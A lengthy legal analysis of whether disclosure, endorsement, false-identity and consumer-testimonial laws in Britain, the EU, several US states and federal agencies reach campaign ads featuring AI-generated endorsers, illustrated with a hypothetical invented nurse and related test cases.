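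The reply also works well for the criminals ad, where the people on screen and the sponsor are on opposite sides. Once viewers see the rival's name, it is obvious that the praise for Lee is an attack. In the nurse ad, the sponsor's name adds much less, because the same line would appear under a real nurse. Viewers learn from it that the campaign selected this testimonial, which is true of every endorsement in a campaign ad. To know how sceptical to be, they would need to know how often campaigns invent the endorser, and nobody knows that. Voters who ignored all such ads to be safe would penalise the campaigns that found a real nurse.

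Voters also have to see the statement and recognise the name. The Electoral Reform Society's *Briefing on Imprints* (2026) reports research on the 2024 general election in Britain, the first with digital imprints across the country. Of the material that needed an imprint, 68.9 percent had one in some form, but only 5.7 percent met all the requirements, with an imprint that was within the material, visible and legible. For half of the material with an imprint, the imprint was a click away, and 37.7 percent of the imprints were illegible, mostly because of tiny text.

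The briefing also describes experiments on "clandestine campaigning", the researchers' term for material that makes partisan claims under a label that looks non-partisan. Such material can gain an advantage because viewers don't see the party cue that would put them on guard. The advantage was larger over ads with party branding than over ads with only an imprint, which suggests that party branding makes viewers more sceptical than an imprint does. Viewers would be least sceptical of an ad from a group called "Nurses for Better Hospitals", with a correct imprint and an invented nurse.

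### What happens when someone clips the ad

The reply depends on the statement staying with the ad. British promoters must include the imprint so that it stays with the material when others share it unaltered, but they have no duty beyond that. In an Electoral Commission example, a party tweets an image with an imprint inside it. A registered campaign group crops out the imprint and posts the image on Facebook without adding its own, which is an offence. A candidate who shares the cropped image must add an imprint, but a member of the public who shares it need not, because the rules for unpaid material do not apply to ordinary people.

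The same could easily happen to the nurse ad. Suppose the campaign posts a thirty-second video with a proper imprint in the last few seconds, and a supporter reposts only the ten seconds in which the nurse gives her job and her vote. Hundreds of people share the clip. The campaign has complied, and neither the supporter nor the people who shared the clip have a duty to name the sponsor. Most viewers see a nurse explaining her vote in a neighbour's feed, and because they can't see that a campaign is involved, they can't allow for its interests. The clip looks like a post from a real nurse or from the avatar account.

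Some placement rules make this more likely. Australia requires the statement at the end of a video, and American television ads must show the written disclaimer at the end for at least four seconds, so a clip that stops early loses it. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Authorisation placement, formatting, and language* recommends embedding the statement in the image itself, so that shared copies and screenshots include it. Britain's Electoral Commission gives similar advice for video. A statement shown throughout the video would survive trimming, though someone could still crop it out, and none of the four rules requires this.

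Some clips come from people who aren't supporters. New York's rule did not require the people who recirculated Cuomo's deleted video to add the sponsor's name. New York does require committees to file copies of their ads with their financial statements, and election officials keep the copies for a year. A journalist can compare a clip with the filed copy, but a voter scrolling past is unlikely to.

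### The European Union without Google and Meta

The European Union has tried to make sponsors visible outside the ad as well. Regulation 2024/900 has applied to political advertising across the member states since October 2025 and, as the Electoral Reform Society notes, established a public ad library. Anyone who found the clipped nurse ad could look there for the full version and its sponsor.

But Google and Meta have withdrawn from political advertising in the Union, and a library can hold only the ads that sponsors openly buy. The nurse ad could now appear on Facebook or YouTube in two ways. Its sponsor might buy space while concealing that the ad is political, and would then be unlikely to supply the details the regulation was meant to collect. Or the campaign and its supporters might post the video for free, and without a sale the platform would have no occasion to ask who is paying.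 The withdrawal probably reduces the number of invented nurses that European voters see in paid ads on these platforms, but it moves the rest into unpaid posts and disguised ads, where sponsors are hardest to identify. It does not affect the avatar account, which never bought an ad.

Britain may face the same question. In the UK Parliament, *Lord Doyle's amendment, After Clause 73* would extend the existing ban on political advertising on television and radio to online video and audio services such as YouTube. The Lords had not considered it by late November. It would stop the paid version of the nurse ad on those services, along with any honest endorsement a campaign paid to show there. It would leave the unpaid version of the ad to the imprint rules.

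## Laws against false claims of support and false identity

Voters can't tell from a correct sponsor label whether anybody real supports the candidate. A few American states passed endorsement laws long before campaigns could generate synthetic people. These laws forbid a campaign to claim support that it doesn't have, or that the supporter hasn't agreed to make public. Related laws forbid campaign callers to claim a false identity and, in federal elections, forbid one campaign to pose as another. None of these laws depends on how the sponsor made the material, so they can apply to an ad that uses an actor as well as one that uses a generated nurse.

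### Three state endorsement laws

Under section 106.143(4) in the Florida Senate's *Campaign Financing* (2025), a candidate, or a person acting on the candidate's behalf, may not "represent that any person or organization supports such candidate" without that supporter's "specific approval in writing". The rule applies even when the claim is true, so a campaign that quotes a real supporter breaks it if she agreed only over the phone.

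The rule has large gaps. It seems not to cover groups that spend money independently of the candidate, or party committees promoting their own nominees. If Lee's party, rather than Lee's campaign, ran the nurse ad, nobody would need a signature. The rule also doesn't cover claims of support for a ballot measure, or an invented person who only attacks Lee's rival. The section exempts messages that a candidate, the candidate's supporters or a political committee post for free on a website where anyone can post for free. So Lee's campaign needs written approval from a supporter who appears in a television ad, but apparently not from one who appears in a video on its YouTube channel. Only wilful violations carry a penalty, a fine of up to $2,500 per count according to the Florida Senate's *Civil penalties* (2023). Sponsors had spent an average of about $620,000 on each AI ad in the Wesleyan Media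 Project's October count.

Minnesota's section 211B.02, as set out in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Fair Campaign Practices*, forbids anyone to "knowingly make, directly or indirectly, a false claim" that a candidate or ballot question has the support of a major party, a party unit or an organisation. It also forbids anyone to state "in written campaign material" that a candidate or ballot question has an individual's support "without first getting written permission from the individual".

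The second sentence applies to everyone, including independent groups, and has no exemption for unpaid posts. But it covers only written material, a term the chapter doesn't define. The chapter's rules on authorisation statements distinguish written material from broadcasts and treat websites and social media pages as written communications. If the same distinction applies here, the second sentence covers a leaflet or Facebook post that quotes the nurse, but probably not a television ad in which she speaks. It is unclear whether it covers an online video with captions. In 2025 Minnesota repealed a separate section on false statements about candidates, 211B.06, but kept this one.

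Washington State has narrowed its law in stages. In 1984 the legislature banned any "false claim stating or implying the support or endorsement of any person or organization". That wording fits the nurse ad very well. A later version applied only to sponsors who acted with "actual malice", meaning they knew the claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In 2007 the state supreme court struck down a neighbouring clause on free speech grounds because it didn't require a false statement to be defamatory. In 2009 the legislature responded by adding a defamation test to the whole section, including the endorsement clause.

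Washington State's *Political advertising or electioneering communication* (RCW 29B.30.070, numbered RCW 42.17A.335 until 1 January 2026) makes a false claim of endorsement a violation only if it is also "libel or defamation per se". The statement must tend to expose "a living person" to hatred, contempt or ridicule, to deprive that person of public confidence, or to injure someone's business or occupation. The complainant must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence.

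The legislature explained in 2009 that a false endorsement could meet this test because a person or organisation wrongly named as a supporter may lose public confidence or suffer in business. This reasoning fits a real nurse whose patients think she has taken sides. An invented nurse has no reputation to lose, and the ad flatters Lee, so it defames nobody. Washington's law therefore no longer applies, even though the campaign knows its claim is false. A hospital whose badge the invented nurse wore might have a complaint of its own.

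### Can someone who doesn't exist refuse permission?

The Florida and Minnesota rules on individual supporters both require the supporter's permission, which an invented nurse can't give. Read literally, they make the nurse ad unlawful every time, because the campaign represents that a person supports Lee without that person's written approval. But a court could decide that "person" and "individual" mean only real people. The approval rule would then work like a right to control the use of one's own name, and a campaign would not violate it by making up a name.

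Florida's rule on campaign calls and texts gives the narrower reading some support. Section 106.147, reproduced in Public.Law's *Text message and telephone solicitation; disclosure requirements; prohibitions; exemptions; penalties*, forbids callers to claim that they represent a person who hasn't approved this in writing. It separately forbids them to claim that they represent "a nonexistent person or organization". If the lack of approval were enough to cover invented people, the second clause would add nothing. Lawmakers do sometimes prohibit the same thing twice to be safe, but a defence lawyer would point to the difference between the two sections.

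The literal reading also seems to reach too far. If an ad shows a couple telling each other that they're voting for Lee, it represents them, in a sense, as supporters. A poster that mentions "working families" does the same to those families, and no one expects each of them to sign. A court would need some limit, and requiring a real, identifiable person would be easy to apply. A better limit might be to ask whether voters would take the words as one particular person's own statement, which would cover the nurse but not the couple.

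The best argument for the literal reading is that, under the alternative, the state would perversely fine a campaign that quoted a real nurse without the paperwork but not one that invented a nurse. There seems to be no reported Florida decision on this, but the Minnesota Court of Appeals declined to read a similar gap into that state's law in *Niska v. Clayton* (2014). Bonn Clayton, a Republican activist, argued that the first sentence of section 211B.02 mentions only major parties and organisations, and so allows false claims about minor parties. The court answered that a minor party is an organisation. It also asked how the legislature could have meant to allow a false claim of the Libertarian Party's support while penalising a false claim about the candidate's next-door neighbour. Allowing a false claim about an invented neighbour would be at least as odd.

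The same opinion describes the law's purpose in two ways. The court first writes that the law protects organisations and individuals "from being falsely dubbed as supporters", which suggests that it guards real people. It later writes that the law "seeks to protect the electorate from false statements" of endorsement. An invented nurse misleads the electorate as much as a misquoted one, so under this second description the law would apply to the campaign that invented her. However, the case was about a party's endorsement, so the court's remarks about individuals were made in passing, and the opinion is unpublished, which limits its weight in later cases.

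In *Niska*, the court also held that any eligible voter may file a complaint under the chapter, rejecting Clayton's objection that the man who complained about him had no right to do so. The complaint therefore does not have to come from the nurse herself.

The nurse ad is therefore probably unlawful in Minnesota if it runs as a leaflet or a written post. Whether it is lawful on television in Florida is an open question, and the clause about nonexistent people makes the campaign's position somewhat stronger there.

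The advantage of a permission rule over a plain ban on false claims is that an investigator can ask for the signed approval instead of having to prove that the nurse doesn't exist. A real nurse who wants to appear under a pseudonym can still sign an approval privately, since neither section requires the campaign to publish it or file it with election officials. For the same reason, the campaign could refuse to show it to a reporter.

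### What counts as a claim of support

Minnesota's courts have said more about what counts as a claim of support. The reported disputes concern parties and their committees. In a 1979 case, *Schmitt v. McLaughlin*, a candidate put the initials DFL (for the Democratic-Farmer-Labor Party, the state's Democrats) on his advertisements and lawn signs without the party's endorsement. The state supreme court found that the average voter would take the initials to imply endorsement or at least support. He could have avoided the problem by writing "member of" or "affiliated with".

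Clayton was fined $600 even though he never used the word "endorse". He had been at the convention where the Republican Party decided to endorse nobody, but he sent about 7,000 Republicans to a website that carried the party's name and "strongly recommended" three candidates for the state supreme court. In *Republican Party of Minn. v. Miller* (2024), the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld a $250 fine, out of a possible $5,000, against a write-in candidate who had lost the party's primary and then posted a rally flyer with "Republican Party" under his name. Several voters swore that the flyer hadn't confused them, which helped keep the fine low but did not clear him.

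These cases interpret the first sentence of section 211B.02, which covers implied claims. The second sentence forbids campaigns only to "state" an individual's support. The nurse ad's "I'm voting for Lee" is a plain statement, so the wider wording isn't needed to cover it. A stock photograph of a woman in scrubs beside a slogan about hospitals might imply a nurse's support without stating it, and would probably be lawful.

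Michelle MacDonald, a candidate for the state supreme court in 2016, told a newspaper's voter guide that the Republicans' judicial selection committee had endorsed her, according to MPR News' *MN court upholds law against false claims in political campaigns* (2017). Most of the committee's members did support her, but the committee had no power to endorse anyone. The appeal court upheld the ruling against her and noted the finding that she could truthfully have said that most of the committee backed her. Lee's campaign might similarly defend itself by saying that forty real nurses in the county support Lee. The campaign may say so if it has their permission, but their support doesn't make the invented nurse's statement true.

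The hardest thing to prove in cases about false campaign speech is usually that the speaker knew the statement was false. In *Niska* the court threw out a second fine, for a false statement about a judge's vote, because Clayton might only have been careless, and failing to check a fact isn't actual malice. A campaign that has a nurse invented for an ad can't claim it was careless about whether she exists, but a candidate who bought the finished ad from a consultant perhaps could, at least the first time.

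### The three ads under the state laws

| Law | Nurse ad | Criminals ad | Actor ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, written approval | Covered if "person" includes invented people, unless posted free online | Not covered | As for the nurse ad, but the campaign may rely on the actor's signature |
| Minnesota, written permission | Probably covered in a leaflet or post, probably not on television | Arguably covered in a leaflet or post | As for the nurse ad, with the same possible defence |
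| Washington, defamatory false endorsement | Not covered | Arguably covered, if it exposes Lee to contempt | Not covered |

The campaign has a defence for the actor ad that it lacks for the nurse ad. It could add a line to the actor's contract in which she approves the claim that she supports Lee. If she does support Lee, the campaign can argue that the woman on the screen is a supporter who has approved the claim in writing, as the law requires. Only her job is invented, and neither state's permission rule deals with false jobs. A court might reply that the person "so represented" is the nurse in the script and that the actor can't sign for her. This reply is convincing if the script gives the nurse a name and a ward, but less so if she says only "I'm a nurse". An AI-generated woman can't give written approval, so a law that doesn't mention technology may still be easier to enforce against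 the AI version.

The supporter who wrote the words in the re-voiced ad exists and has consented, so the campaign is safe as long as it has the consent in writing and the figure on screen speaks as that supporter. If the writer is a retired accountant and the figure is a nurse, the accountant's written consent covers the opinion, but it's doubtful that it covers presenting the opinion as a nurse's.

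Whether a law covers the criminals ad depends largely on whom its drafters pictured as the wrongdoer. Florida's law applies to a candidate who claims support for "such candidate", meaning the one making the claim, so it doesn't cover Lee's rival, who claims support for Lee. Minnesota's wording has no such limit. Washington's defamation test, which allows the nurse ad, may surprisingly prohibit this one. The rival knowingly makes a false claim that criminals support Lee, and the claim exposes Lee, a living person, to contempt. But the 2009 findings describe harm to the supposed endorser, so a court could hold that harm to Lee's reputation doesn't count under this test. It could also decide that nobody would take the ad as a factual claim about who supports Lee. That second objection would apply in Minnesota too, and it would probably succeed for an ad as broad as Cuomo's video.

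### Rules on false identity

Endorsement laws cover claims that somebody supports a candidate, while false-identity rules cover who is speaking. Florida's provision on calls and texts is the only one of the state laws here that explicitly mentions nonexistent people. It is also broader in some ways than the state's written-approval rule. Its penalties extend to independent groups, and a wilful violation is a misdemeanour. The section's rules on naming the sponsor cover calls for or against a candidate or ballot measure.

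Suppose Lee's campaign phones voters with a generated voice reading the nurse's script: "Hi, I'm Maria, I'm a nurse at the county hospital, and I'm voting for Lee." The section forbids a caller to state or imply that the caller "represents" a nonexistent person. In the clause about written approval, "represents" must mean "acts on behalf of". If it means only that here, the rule covers a caller from an invented "County Nurses' League" but arguably not Maria, who speaks only for herself. If it also means "portrays", the rule covers both. The clause would do little against invented voters under the first meaning, and a prosecutor would have a fair argument for the second. The same would be true of a human caller reading the script under a false name. The section does not apply to the nurse ad on television because it is limited to calls and texts.

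Washington has a narrower identity rule. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *False political advertising defined* lists the use of an assumed name to identify an ad's sponsor as illegal. Like Australia's, this rule stops Lee's campaign from signing the ad with the nurse's name but not from using her in it.

### Posing as another candidate's campaign

In federal elections, the nearest provision is 52 U.S.C. § 30124, on fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority. Public Citizen (2023), a consumer advocacy group, reproduces it in a comment to the FEC. The first part has three elements:

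- The wrongdoer is a federal candidate, or a candidate's employee or agent.
- The wrongdoer fraudulently poses as "acting for or on behalf of any other candidate" or party, or one of their employees or agents.
- The matter is damaging to that other candidate or party.

The second part applies to any person who fraudulently claims to act for a candidate or party in order to solicit donations.

Events in the 1972 presidential race explain why the first part of the provision is written as it is. Operatives for Richard Nixon's campaign published documents that they falsely attributed to Senator Edmund Muskie, a possible opponent, according to Truthout's *FEC Faces Calls to Regulate Deceptive AI in Campaign Ads*. Congress was dealing with campaigns that falsely speak for their rivals, because voters who read a forged Muskie letter hold Muskie responsible for words he never approved. An invented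 voter doesn't claim to speak for any campaign, and Congress wrote nothing in this provision about people who lie about themselves to help their own side.

The nurse ad doesn't meet two elements of the law. Lee's campaign pretends to speak as a voter, who is not a candidate, a party or anyone's agent, and the ad says nothing damaging about another candidate. The actor ad falls short for the same reasons. The criminals ad comes much closer, because its sponsor is a rival candidate and its content damages Lee, but the criminals appear as Lee's admirers and don't claim to work for the campaign. If one of them introduced himself as Lee's local organiser, or if the ad ended with a false line naming Lee's committee as the sponsor, the rival would be posing as Lee's campaign and the law could apply. An outside group that ran the same ad would still not be covered, since the first part of the law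 binds only candidates and their agents.

Public Citizen petitioned the FEC in July 2023 for a rule that would apply the provision to deepfakes of candidates. It argued that a campaign that puts false words in an opponent's mouth is fraudulently speaking "for" that opponent. It tested this argument against four factors from a 2018 statement by Lee Goodman, a former Republican commissioner, which consider whether a message misrepresents who is speaking, lacks adequate disclosure, is believable, and is intended to deceive.

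The argument about disclosure is the most relevant to invented endorsers. Goodman thought that naming the true sponsor would normally cure the confusion. Public Citizen replied that voters who see a convincing deepfake of Smith that names Jones as the sponsor still think Smith said the words. Naming the sponsor does as little to expose the invented nurse, but her ad impersonates no real person. Even on Public Citizen's broad reading, the campaign has to speak for another candidate or party, so the petition would not have covered the nurse ad, the actor ad or the criminals ad.

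Opponents thought the statute did not cover even deepfakes of candidates. Allen Dickerson, a Republican commissioner, called it "directed at fraudulent agency", meaning a false claim to represent or work for another candidate. The Republican National Committee argued that the statute covers only impersonation. It cited AI images from Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign that showed Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former infectious diseases official. On this view, the campaign had broken no rule because it hadn't pretended to be Trump or to act for him. The Democratic National Committee thought the FEC did have the authority to act.

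After nearly a year and more than 2,000 comments, the FEC declined in 2024 to start making a rule. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* reports that the agency instead adopted an interpretive rule, a form of guidance that doesn't bind campaigns. Under this guidance, the existing ban applies "irrespective of the technology used", but the FEC will decide case by case whether the ban covers a deepfake of a candidate. Sean Cooksey, the Republican chair, was concerned that a new rule would exceed the agency's authority and preferred to gain experience through individual cases. Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic vice chair, accepted that the statute was limited but thought the FEC could have clarified points such as the role of disclaimers before the November election.

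The guidance confirms that the statute treats a generated voice claiming to call from Lee's headquarters the same as a hired caller making the same claim. It doesn't bring invented voters under the statute, because technology was not what excluded them.

Only the fundraising part could plausibly cover an invented supporter, and whether it does depends on who uses her. If a swindler with no link to the campaign uses the AI-generated nurse to collect donations supposedly for Lee, the swindler breaks the law by falsely claiming to act for Lee. If Lee's own campaign uses her to make the same appeal, the claim to act for Lee is true and the provision doesn't apply, even though the donors gave money at the request of a nurse who doesn't exist.

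## Consumer rules on fake testimonials and AI-generated performers

Shoppers have better protection against invented people than donors or voters do. If the woman in the nurse ad recommended a cough syrup instead of a candidate, the company behind the ad would break a US federal rule that expressly covers testimonials from people who don't exist. The European Union and the United Kingdom have similar bans, and New York now requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers. But a few words in the definitions of all these laws exclude most campaign material.

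### The federal rule on testimonials

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, began work on its rule on consumer reviews and testimonials in November 2022. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) lists "reviews or endorsements by people who do not exist" first among the practices the agency was considering. The rule, 16 CFR Part 465, became fully effective on 21 October 2024. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025), a model letter to companies that may have broken the rule, reproduces its text.

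Under section 465.2(a), a business may not "write, create, or sell" a consumer review or testimonial that "materially misrepresents, expressly or by implication" any of the following:

- that the person giving it exists
- that this person used the product or service, or had some other experience with it or with the business
- what that experience was

A consumer testimonial is a promotional message that "consumers are likely to believe reflects the opinions, beliefs, or experiences" of someone who has dealt with the product. The test is therefore what the audience is likely to believe, and the text never mentions AI. A company that writes or creates a false testimonial has no express defence of ignorance. One that only runs a false testimonial about its own product is liable if it "knew or should have known" that the testimonial was false. A candidate who bought the finished nurse ad from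 a consultant might avoid liability under Minnesota's endorsement law by pleading carelessness, but a syrup company probably could not do so under the consumer rule.

The test cases would have quite different results if "Lee" were a cough syrup instead of a candidate. The nurse ad and the actor ad would both break the rule because the nurse does not exist, and a signed release from the actress would not change that. The avatar account would break the rule if the syrup company ran it, but not if a fan did, because a fan is not a business.

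In the criminals ad, a rival manufacturer would invent disreputable customers for Lee's syrup. The ban on creating false testimonials could apply to the rival because it covers testimonials about anybody's product. The ban on running them covers only testimonials about the advertiser's own products, so it would not apply to a rival that paid to show a fake made by somebody else. A joke as obvious as Cuomo's video would probably be lawful in any case, since few consumers would believe it.

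The re-voiced ad is harder to classify. A real customer wrote the words, and the company could argue that showing a different face is not a material falsehood. The FTC's Endorsement Guides, which explain how the agency interprets the general law on deceptive advertising, are stricter. They advise companies that present people as actual customers to use actual customers in both the audio and the video, or to disclose clearly that they haven't.

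The Guides also allow some fiction. The Association of National Advertisers (ANA, 2024) reprints an example in which one shopper in a supermarket tells another how clean a detergent gets her clothes. The FTC calls this an "obviously fictional dramatization" and doesn't treat it as an endorsement. By that reasoning, the scene with the couple at the kitchen table wouldn't be an endorsement either, but a nurse telling the camera what she takes for her own cough would be making one.

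Part 465 also covers the commercial equivalent of "Nurses for Better Hospitals". It bars a company from presenting an organisation it controls as a source of independent opinions on products like its own. The FTC's letter gives the example of a case against trampoline sellers who ran supposedly unbiased review sites, brought in 2017, before the rule existed.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

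The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive blacklists certain practices as unfair in all circumstances. Since May 2022 the list has included submitting false consumer reviews or endorsements to promote products, or commissioning someone else to submit them. A regulator who proves that a company did this doesn't have to prove that it influenced anyone's purchase.

The United Kingdom's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 works the same way. In April 2025, several practices involving online reviews became "banned practices", which are automatically unfair (Taylor Wessing, 2026). The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces the Act and can fine a company up to 10 percent of its global turnover, according to TLT's *CMA steps up its crackdown on fake and misleading reviews* (2026). In *Direct consumer enforcement*, written for the CMA, Cochrane (2026) warned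 that a business could break the law by asking its own staff to review its products. Because the ban concentrates on reviews, a scripted nurse in a television ad for cough syrup might fit better under the Act's general prohibition on misleading consumers.

### New York's synthetic performer law

New York requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers in commercial ads. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the requirement, an amendment to section 396-b of the General Business Law, on 11 December 2025, according to the National Law Review (2025), and it took effect on 9 June 2026. Neumann (2026), in *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law*, calls New York the first state to require this disclosure.

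The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) defines a synthetic performer as a digital asset that someone creates or modifies with generative AI "or a software algorithm". The asset must be intended to look like a performance by "a human performer who is not recognizable as any identifiable natural performer". The definition therefore covers an AI-generated woman in scrubs but not a deepfake of a famous actress, because viewers can recognise her. The words "software algorithm" seem to include older kinds of computer animation if the result passes for a person.

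The duty to disclose applies to an advertiser who meets three conditions:

1. The advertiser is "engaged in the business of dealing in any property or service".
2. The advertiser produces or creates an ad for that property or service, "for any commercial purpose".
3. The advertiser has "actual knowledge" that a synthetic performer is in the ad.

The actual-knowledge requirement is easier on advertisers than the FTC's "should have known" standard. A company that orders an ad from an agency may not have actual knowledge if it never asks who the woman in it is, which gives it a reason not to ask.

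The law exempts audio ads, so a radio ad featuring an invented nurse needs no disclosure. It also exempts ads that use AI only to translate a human performer's words. Ads for films, television programmes, video games and similar works are exempt if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work does. Newspapers, broadcasters, streaming services and other media that carry an unlawful ad are not liable for it.

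The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* notes that the statute doesn't define a single violation, so an ad that ran a thousand times might count as one violation or a thousand. The statute also names no enforcer and gives individuals no express right to sue. The firm expects the state's Attorney General to enforce it under general powers.

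The advertiser must "conspicuously disclose" that a synthetic performer is in the ad, in wording of its own choice. A line such as "the woman in this ad is not a real person" would presumably do. The duty depends on whether the person shown is synthetic, not on whether the testimonial is true. The syrup version of the re-voiced ad therefore needs the disclosure even though a real customer holds the opinion, while the actor ad doesn't need it even though nobody holds the opinion. The FTC rule treats the nurse ad and the actor ad alike because it regulates the false testimonial, so it complements the disclosure law, which regulates the use of synthetic performers.

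### Why these laws miss the nurse ad

With Lee a candidate again, the nurse ad fails several conditions of the FTC rule, and failing any one of them would put the ad outside the rule.

The FTC's authority comes from a statute on deceptive practices "in or affecting commerce", and its rules can't go further than the statute. Lee's campaign engages in commerce when it buys airtime, but the deception concerns a vote. The rule binds a "business", defined as an individual, partnership, corporation or other commercial entity that sells products or services. Lee's campaign is asking for votes and sells nothing. The speaker must also look like a consumer with experience of a product, service or business. If Lee is already in office, the nurse might say that Lee's staff found her mother a hospital bed, but the campaign wouldn't be selling that help, even if a lawyer called it a service.

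European and British law reach the same result by regulating "traders", meaning anyone acting for purposes connected with their own trade, business, craft or profession. The conduct they ban must relate to promoting or supplying a product to a consumer. A party seeking votes is not promoting a product, and people are not acting as consumers when they decide how to vote.

The most important limit in New York's law is probably the requirement that the ad be for property or a service that the advertiser deals in, rather than the requirement of a "commercial purpose". A consultant who makes the nurse ad for a fee has a commercial purpose, deals in a service, and knows that the nurse is synthetic, but the service is video production and the ad promotes Lee. For the same reason, the law would not have covered Cuomo's video if it had been in force, although the video's drug dealers and pimps closely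 fit the definition of a synthetic performer.

This limit seems inconsistent with the reasons the bill's supporters gave. The bill's official justification, quoted by the law firm MSK, includes a warning that synthetic performers and manipulated media "contribute to a false news narrative". That concern is more about public debate than consumer products. New York has a separate election law for deceptive campaign media, and whether any state could extend a testimonial rule to politics is a free speech question.

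### Where campaigns come close to commerce

Campaigns do sell some products. Suppose Lee's campaign sells caps in an online shop, where the invented nurse appears in one and says, "I've worn mine through forty night shifts and it still looks new." That is a consumer testimonial about a product, published by its seller. The campaign has two defences. The FTC's statute generally doesn't cover non-profit corporations, and the campaign can say that the sale is really fundraising, because the FEC counts the price of campaign merchandise as a contribution. A private company that sells Lee caps for profit has neither defence.

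If the nurse says only "I'm voting for Lee, get your cap today", she claims no experience with the cap, so the FTC rule probably doesn't apply. New York's law could apply, because its test is whether the ad is for property the advertiser deals in. It is unclear whether a campaign with an online shop is "engaged in the business of dealing" in caps. If it is, New Yorkers would see a disclosure when the nurse promotes a cap but not when she promotes the candidate.

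Fundraising appeals fall further outside these laws. A donor who answers the nurse's request for $25 gets nothing in return, so there is no product, service or property for the laws to cover. The campaign's position is weaker if donors receive something of value, such as a signed book, and the nurse praises it.

Paid influencers who are real people don't violate the FTC rule's ban on testimonials from people who don't exist, whoever pays them. The FTC says in its Q&A that the rule doesn't govern how influencers disclose their ties to brands, though hiding a tie could violate the general law on deception. Synthetic influencers are a harder case. The rule applies when a cosmetics company pays a synthetic persona's operator to have her say that a face cream cured her rash, but not when Lee's campaign pays the operator to have her say that she's voting for Lee, even if her followers, her face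 and the fee are the same.

Firms that sell avatar services are clearly businesses, so one that promotes itself with an invented campaign manager who says its avatars won her the election breaks the FTC rule. A firm that makes the cough syrup ad for a client has created a false testimonial and is liable along with the client. Making the nurse ad for Lee is lawful under the rule, because whether the rule applies depends on what the testimonial is about.

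In 2024 the FTC tried to hold a toolmaker responsible by obtaining an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate customer reviews. It set the order aside in December 2025 in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

Section 465.8, on fake indicators of social media influence such as followers and likes, is the provision that comes closest to covering campaigns. It binds "anyone", not just businesses. Fake followers include "purported individual accounts not associated with a real individual", which describes the avatar account almost perfectly. Buyers break the rule only if they misrepresent their own importance "for a commercial purpose", so Lee's campaign could apparently buy 50,000 invented followers without violating it. But a seller is liable if the followers "can be used" for such a purpose by individuals or businesses. A prosecutor could argue that followers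 are interchangeable, and that the firm would have sold the same ones to a restaurant. The firm would answer that followers attached to Lee's account can inflate only Lee's political standing. The FTC's summary in the warning letter favours the firm, because it describes the whole prohibition in terms of the buyer's commercial purpose.

### Enforcement so far

The FTC waited more than a year before taking its first public step under the rule. On 22 December 2025 it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. In the letters, which are not findings of liability, the FTC threatens a lawsuit and civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. Florida's endorsement law caps penalties at $2,500 per count. Only the FTC can threaten a lawsuit and penalties under the rule, because it gives misled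 customers no right to sue.

KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (August 2026) calls the letters the agency's first coordinated sweep under the rule. The template letter describes fairly mundane misconduct in which all the reviewers are real people. In its example, a company pays employees for five-star reviews from friends and family, and gathers reviews from people who never used its products.

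| Date | Who | Conduct involving reviews | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Fashion Nova (US) | Blocking negative reviews | Nearly $2.4 million in refunds |
| January 2025 | Google (UK) | Weak processes against fake reviews | Undertakings to improve them |
| December 2025 | Ten unnamed companies (US) | Possible violations of the FTC rule | Warning letters |
| March 2026 | Autotrader, Feefo, Dignity, Just Eat, Pasta Evangelists (UK) | Possible breaches of the law on misleading reviews | Investigations still open in October |
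| October 2026 | Digital Forensics (US) | "Deceptive review practices" | Temporary court halt |
| November 2026 | Shein (US) | Filtering out low ratings | $100 million for all claims, subject to court approval |

Shein, the online clothing retailer, agreed to by far the largest payment, but the payment also covers late deliveries, scarce customer service and unsupported claims about cotton suppliers (Richards, 2026, *Did you order from Shein?*). The FTC alleged that Shein's system automatically approved four- and five-star reviews containing certain words and sent lower-rated reviews with the same words for extra screening. Shein neither admits nor denies this. The Fashion Nova refunds that the FTC (2025) announced also concerned hidden complaints from real customers, as did part of a $1.95 million settlement with the shoe seller Hey Dude.

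The Digital Forensics case might involve invented customers, but *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026) mentions deceptive review practices without describing them. The company sold help to victims of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to release sexual images. Smalley (2026) reported in The Record that it allegedly took at least $60 million.

British results are similar. The CMA sent advisory letters to 54 firms after a sweep of more than 100 review publishers, and Taylor Wessing reports that 90 percent of the firms made changes. The five investigations of March 2026 were the first formal cases on fake reviews under the new Act. The CMA imposed more than £11.8 million in fines between April and mid-October 2026, but the seven cases it settled in that period concerned pricing.

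The law clearly bans testimonials from invented customers and sets large penalties, but these cases mostly concern companies that suppressed real customers' criticism. That may be because filtering out criticism leaves traces in a company's own software, while showing that a customer doesn't exist is as hard as showing that the nurse doesn't.

### Complaints to the advertising industry

In many countries the advertising industry also regulates itself, through a written code and a body that rules on complaints. The United Kingdom's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) accepts complaints about ads for products such as cough syrup, but its code exempts ads whose main function is to influence voters. It would therefore reject a complaint about the nurse ad without considering whether the nurse is real.

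New Zealand has a separate Advertising Standards Authority, which does take complaints about election ads. Its *Guidance Note on Advocacy Advertising* (2025) says that such ads must clearly state the advertiser's identity and position. The code also requires truthful presentation, and the authority applied this rule to a political newspaper ad by the lobby group Hobson's Pledge. It found three of the ad's claims about customary marine title misleading, according to its media release, *Misleading claims in Hobson’s Pledge wrap advertisement breached the Advertising Standards Code*.

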